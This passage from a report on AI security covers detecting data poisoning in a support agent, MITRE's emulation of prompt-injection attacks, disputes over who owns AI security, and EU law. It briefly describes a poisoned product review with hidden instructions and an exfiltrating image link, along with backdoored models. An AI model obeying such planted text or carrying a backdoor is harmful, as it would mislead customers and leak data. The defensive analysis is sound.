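| What do the messages have in common? | The same product | The same unusual wording |
| What else changed? | Returns and phone calls rose too | Only chats with the agent changed |
| What came before? | A sale, a recall or a change of season | A series of refused requests |

None of these signs is conclusive. An attacker can spread messages over many accounts, or poison the data slowly so that the change looks like drift. A popular post can also lead honest customers to copy the same wording.

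To find out where the change began, the company can put the same 200 questions to the live agent every night, using test accounts whose records never change. If the answers stay much the same while refund requests rise, customers' behaviour has probably changed. If the answers change on a night without a release, the model, its instructions, its tools or the machine it runs on has probably been altered. Some variation is normal, so the company should first measure it over several ordinary weeks. This test would not detect a backdoor that needs a secret phrase.

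Staff can turn off the refund tool and pause retraining while they investigate, as they would during a rollback. Both steps are easy to reverse if the cause turns out to be a faulty kettle.

### Rehearsing known attacks

A company can test its alarms and defences by repeating the known steps of real attackers to see which ones the defences stop and which ones anybody notices. Security engineers call this emulation. Red teamers, by contrast, search for new ways to attack.

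MITRE has begun to extend this practice to AI. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Scripts set up the exercise, and the team can choose the model. In May 2026 MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automated attack emulation, which would let a team run AI and conventional attack steps together. The announcement includes no results, so it does not show how well the exercises predict a company's response to a real attack.

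As with any fixed set of attacks, a system can pass every emulated attack and still fail against a new one. Emulation is most useful for finding broken alarms. After every release, the appliance company could post a harmless version of the poisoned review in its test copy, with the picture pointing to one of the company's own servers. An alert should reach the engineer on duty within a few minutes, even if the chat page blocks the picture. If none arrives, the company knows it would also miss an attacker's early attempts.

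## Who is responsible and what standards and laws require

An alert about the support agent could go to the appliance company's security team, the data scientists who trained the model, or the developers of the chat page. If nobody has decided in advance who should respond, each group may assume another is dealing with it. Some specialists would leave AI to the existing security team, some want separate controls designed for models, and others prefer a shared pipeline with a specialist for each part. European law makes companies responsible for some of this work but lets them divide it among their staff.

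### The case for existing security teams

Attackers usually choose the easiest method that works, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no real incident that involved gradients, the calculations that attacks such as FGSM use to decide how to alter each pixel. They also studied a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades.

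More recent evidence also shows AI breaches arising from problems that a conventional security team already knows how to fix. In a study by IBM (2026), more than 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI.

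IBM sells security products, and its study covers organisations that have had a data breach, so the 20% figure is not the rate among companies in general. The 92% figure should also be judged against how common weak controls were everywhere, since only 40% of organisations used any access controls on AI models and data.

Developers mostly report software problems too. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and classified the problems and solutions in a sample of 753:

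| Area | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The first two rows contain 84% of the problems. That includes 325 compatibility faults, such as crashes caused by an unsupported file type, which many security teams would not count. Without them the share is still 80%.

All this evidence over-represents noticeable attacks. Developers cannot report a backdoor they have not noticed. The phishing study looked only at samples that made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

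A simple attack can also be unconventional. Hiding an instruction in a product review requires no mathematics, but a security team that knows only software might not think of reviews as a way into the database.

### The case for separate model controls

Evans and Shorov write that attacks such as poisoning and model theft "do not map cleanly to conventional software risks", so they want controls designed for machine learning. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives three structural reasons why conventional supply-chain defences fall short:

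- Non-determinism: training twice on the same data can give different weights, so a user cannot check a model by rebuilding it.
- Behavioural coupling: one part can change how another behaves, as a new chat template changes a model's answers.
- Multi-parent lineage: a model can descend from several models and datasets, as the returns classifier does.

The shortage of solutions in the developers' discussions supports this position. Nguyen and colleagues found roughly one solution for every five model problems and one for every 13 data problems, compared with about one for every two or three software problems. The solution counts for models and data include only the main kinds, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

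Responding to an incident is harder as well. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that established procedures work for data leaks but largely not for model tampering, model theft or manipulated inputs. An ordinary security team alerted to odd refunds, for example, might reset passwords and leave the poisoned model running. The paper calls for tested instructions on when to freeze fine-tuning, cut off access or restore an older model.

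*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) warns that people who don't distinguish machine-learning security from general IT security may trust established measures too much. It cites interviews in which almost two-thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned.

But controls outside a model can address some attacks on it. The appliance company's database check, for example, is ordinary code. Specialist controls can also be weak. Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences. Specialist controls are most clearly needed where no outside check can detect the harm, for example when a poisoned model gives slightly wrong safety advice about a kettle.

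### One pipeline with several specialists

The third position combines much of both arguments. *SecMLOps* describes one lifecycle in which data engineers, data scientists and software engineers each have their own security duties. One person coordinates their work, while a security specialist assesses and monitors the system and leads incident response. Evans and Shorov also recommend placing a security practitioner in the machine-learning team, and describe MLSecOps as a layer on top of existing security, which should already be mature.

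A small survey suggests why the mix of backgrounds could help. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals about their training, experience and concern about attacks on machine learning. Concern was associated with both measures of a security background (*p* = 0.017 and 0.035) but with neither measure of a machine-learning background (*p* = 0.056 and 0.101). This evidence is weak, because 0.035 and 0.056 are hardly different even though they fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off, and some of the recruiting took place at a cybersecurity conference.

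The main objection is that many companies don't have the specialists. In interviews for *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), staff in the semiconductor industry described overlapping and unclear duties for data, pipelines and deployment. One said that data scientists ran the entire pipeline because most teams had no dedicated data or machine-learning engineers. The interviews were about collaboration rather than security, but the same shortage would make a diagram with six specialist roles unhelpful to a small team.

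Such a team can still name a person for each decision. At the appliance company, the security lead could be responsible for access rights and the response to alerts, and the data owner for the ticket archive. A data scientist could be responsible for the behavioural tests if someone else approves exceptions. One person can hold several of these jobs, but should not approve their own changes.

### Who does the work now

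Two surveys asked about responsibility in different ways. One is from ISACA's *AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, and the other is by Acuvity, an AI security vendor, as reported by Security Magazine.

| Answer | Ultimate responsibility, ISACA poll (%) | Leads AI security, Acuvity survey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Board or executives | 28 | Not given |
| Chief information officer (ISACA adds chief technology officer) | 18 | 29 |
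| Chief data officer | Not given | 17 |
| Infrastructure team | Not given | 15 |
| Chief information security officer | 13 | 14.5 |
| Don't know | 20 | Not given |

The chief information security officer, who usually leads other security work, is well down both lists. Security staff may still be involved, since a chief information officer can delegate the work to them. The 20% who don't know are more worrying, because an incident leaves little time to find out.

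Disagreement also appears common. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security products, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 73% reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. The most cited source of AI breaches, at 35%, was malware in public model and code repositories. This malware does not clearly belong to either MLSecOps or DevSecOps, because a model scanner has to find it but it is an ordinary program. The survey's breach figures are uncertain because 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered a breach in the past year.

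Clear ownership may help. IT Brief New Zealand describes an April and May 2026 survey by the security research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. Among security chiefs who were optimistic about managing AI, 74% reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance and 81% controlled the AI security budget. However, optimistic security chiefs don't necessarily have secure systems, and well-run companies may simply have both clear ownership and confident managers.

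An organisation can also have a formal AI risk programme that the people who should follow it don't know about. *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, in FM magazine, describes a SANS Institute survey in which half of 57 senior security executives and 36% of 536 practitioners said their organisation had such a programme. The real gap could be much smaller or larger because the survey included so few executives, and the two groups may work for different organisations.

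Companies run conventional checks more often than checks on models. The security vendor Darktrace asked which controls organisations use against the risks of generative AI, and Darktrace's *The Attack Surface* gives these answers:

| Control | Organisations using it (%) |
|---|---|
| Identity or role-based access | 60 |
| Data loss prevention | 54 |
| Model monitoring or drift detection | 42 |
| Only self-hosted tools or models | 41 |
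| Blocking public AI tools | 39 |
| Prompt filters or other input and output controls | 34 |
| None | 4 |

Several of these controls protect a company from its own employees' use of chatbots, so they reveal little about how it secures the AI products it sells. The list also omits checks on training data and signatures on models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), which Google commissioned, likewise found that data exposure was companies' main concern. Most companies were unsure whether they could secure their AI systems, and they blamed skills gaps and limited understanding of the newer risks.

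### The allied agencies' guidance

Australia's cybersecurity agency published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and expanded it in March 2026. The official list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), names partner agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The American partner, the National Security Agency, lists the guidance among its own advisories.

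The guidance divides the supply chain into six components, where the Coalition for Secure AI used four. As TechInformed explains, any of them can introduce a weakness. Infrastructure and hardware share a row here because the advice for them is the same:

| Component | Example of a risk | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned records | Quarantine outside data and test it on isolated systems |
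| Models | A hidden backdoor, or code in a model file | Use safe formats, keep a registry of approved versions and repeat performance tests |
| Software | A package with a name like a trusted one | Verify its integrity, scan it and limit its permissions |
| Infrastructure and hardware | A flaw in the driver for an AI chip | Require signed drivers and firmware, and separate the management network |
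| Third-party services | A break-in at a supplier | Write audit rights, data use and shared duties into the contract |

Organisations should ask suppliers for both an SBOM and an AIBOM, or equivalent records. They should also model threats, map vulnerabilities and keep an incident response plan for the AI supply chain. The March edition added the data quarantine, the performance tests and a section on revising risk management.

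Two of the agencies' suggestions are less effective than they sound. The agencies recommend reproducible builds, in which a user rebuilds a model from its components and compares its checksum with the original's, but this rarely works for a large model. They also suggest that fine-tuning or pruning (removing some weights) can reduce poisoning. It sometimes does, but Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor was as strong after further training as before. The agencies acknowledge that it can be hard to verify how well specialist security tools work.

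The guidance is voluntary, but a customer can make any part of it binding by putting it in a contract. The guidance is also a useful compromise in the debate over teams, because it keeps general supply-chain security in place and adds measures specific to AI.

### Voluntary standards

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework groups its practices under four aims: prepare the organisation, protect the software, produce well-secured software and respond to vulnerabilities. A companion document from July 2024 adds tasks for generative AI, such as checking training data for poisoning before use and protecting model weights. It covers developing models but not operating them, so a company that only runs a model also needs other guidance.

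Two other NIST documents help with planning. One classifies attacks on machine learning, and the allied agencies map their risks to it. The other, the AI Risk Management Framework, covers the design, development, use and evaluation of AI systems and is voluntary, according to TechInformed. The secure-development documents are also voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires them.

ETSI, a European standards body, announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI in 13 principles, which cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. They include modelling threats, tracking assets, documenting data and prompts, testing before release and disposing of old models safely. A developer who supplies model components to others must publish cryptographic hashes of those components.

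The standard assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians, which makes it more useful than most guidance for deciding who does what. The appliance company has all three roles because it fine-tunes the support model, runs the agent and controls the tickets. It could use these roles even if one team did all the work.

The word "must" in EN 304 223 binds only those who choose to follow the standard. Under EU product law, a standard gives a product a legal presumption of compliance only when the European Commission has cited it for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act, so following EN 304 223 does not necessarily satisfy the Act.

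The Cloud Security Alliance planned four papers for 2025: an overview of MLOps, a guide to DevSecOps practices in MLOps, a threat model and a reference architecture. The overview came out that August. The alliance put the threat model out for open review until 17 April 2026. The overview briefly describes what security teams do but leaves a full account of security roles to the planned reference architecture. Companies that want a clear division of duties will find more in the ETSI standard than in the overview.

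### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and hardware sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It takes effect in stages:

| Date | Duty on manufacturers |
|---|---|
| Since 11 September 2026 | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| From 11 December 2027 | Meet the security requirements for products and for handling vulnerabilities |

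The reporting duty already applies, even to products that were on sale before it began. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From December 2027 it must also assess cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix flaws that appear during a support period, normally at least five years. It needs an SBOM that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies.

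Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs become training data and reinforce the bias.

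The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for such software until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Providers should therefore check the deadline in the Act's current consolidated text rather than in older guides.

The appliance company's support agent probably falls under neither set of security requirements. Answering questions about kettles is not a high-risk use, and the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover websites that don't support a product's functions. Data protection law still applies to customers' records. If the company built the agent into the app that controls its ovens, the Cyber Resilience Act could cover the app and the remote service the app needs to work.

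### One product under two laws

Suppose the company also writes a program that ranks job applicants and sells it to other employers, who install it on their own servers. The program is both a software product and a high-risk AI system, so both laws apply. Much of the evidence can serve twice:

| Evidence | Use under the Cyber Resilience Act | Use under Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model for code, data and models | Supports the cybersecurity risk assessment | Shows which attacks on AI the company considered |
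| SBOM | Required | Helps to find software weaknesses, but does not cover training data |
| AIBOM and data records | Not required by name, but can support the risk assessment | Help to show how the company guards against poisoning |
| Attack tests on the whole product | Help to show that its protections work | Help to show that it resists manipulation |
| Accuracy tests | Not required | Required, because the instructions for use must state the accuracy |

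Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Act's requirements for both products and vulnerability handling counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. But the EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes legal responsibility for the product, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so a file that covers only packages and passwords would not be enough. The manufacturer still has to show accuracy and robustness separately. It may also need other evidence if Article 15 applies to its product before this way of complying becomes available in December 2027.

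Incident reports are harder to reuse across the two laws because the triggers and deadlines differ. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the program, the 24-hour deadline applies even if no applicant was harmed. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, such as breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days of learning of them. A poisoned model that unlawfully rejects older applicants could count as a serious incident even if no one has found a software vulnerability. The company can keep one incident log for both laws, but the person on duty needs to check each incident against both sets of criteria, starting with the law that has the 24-hour deadline.
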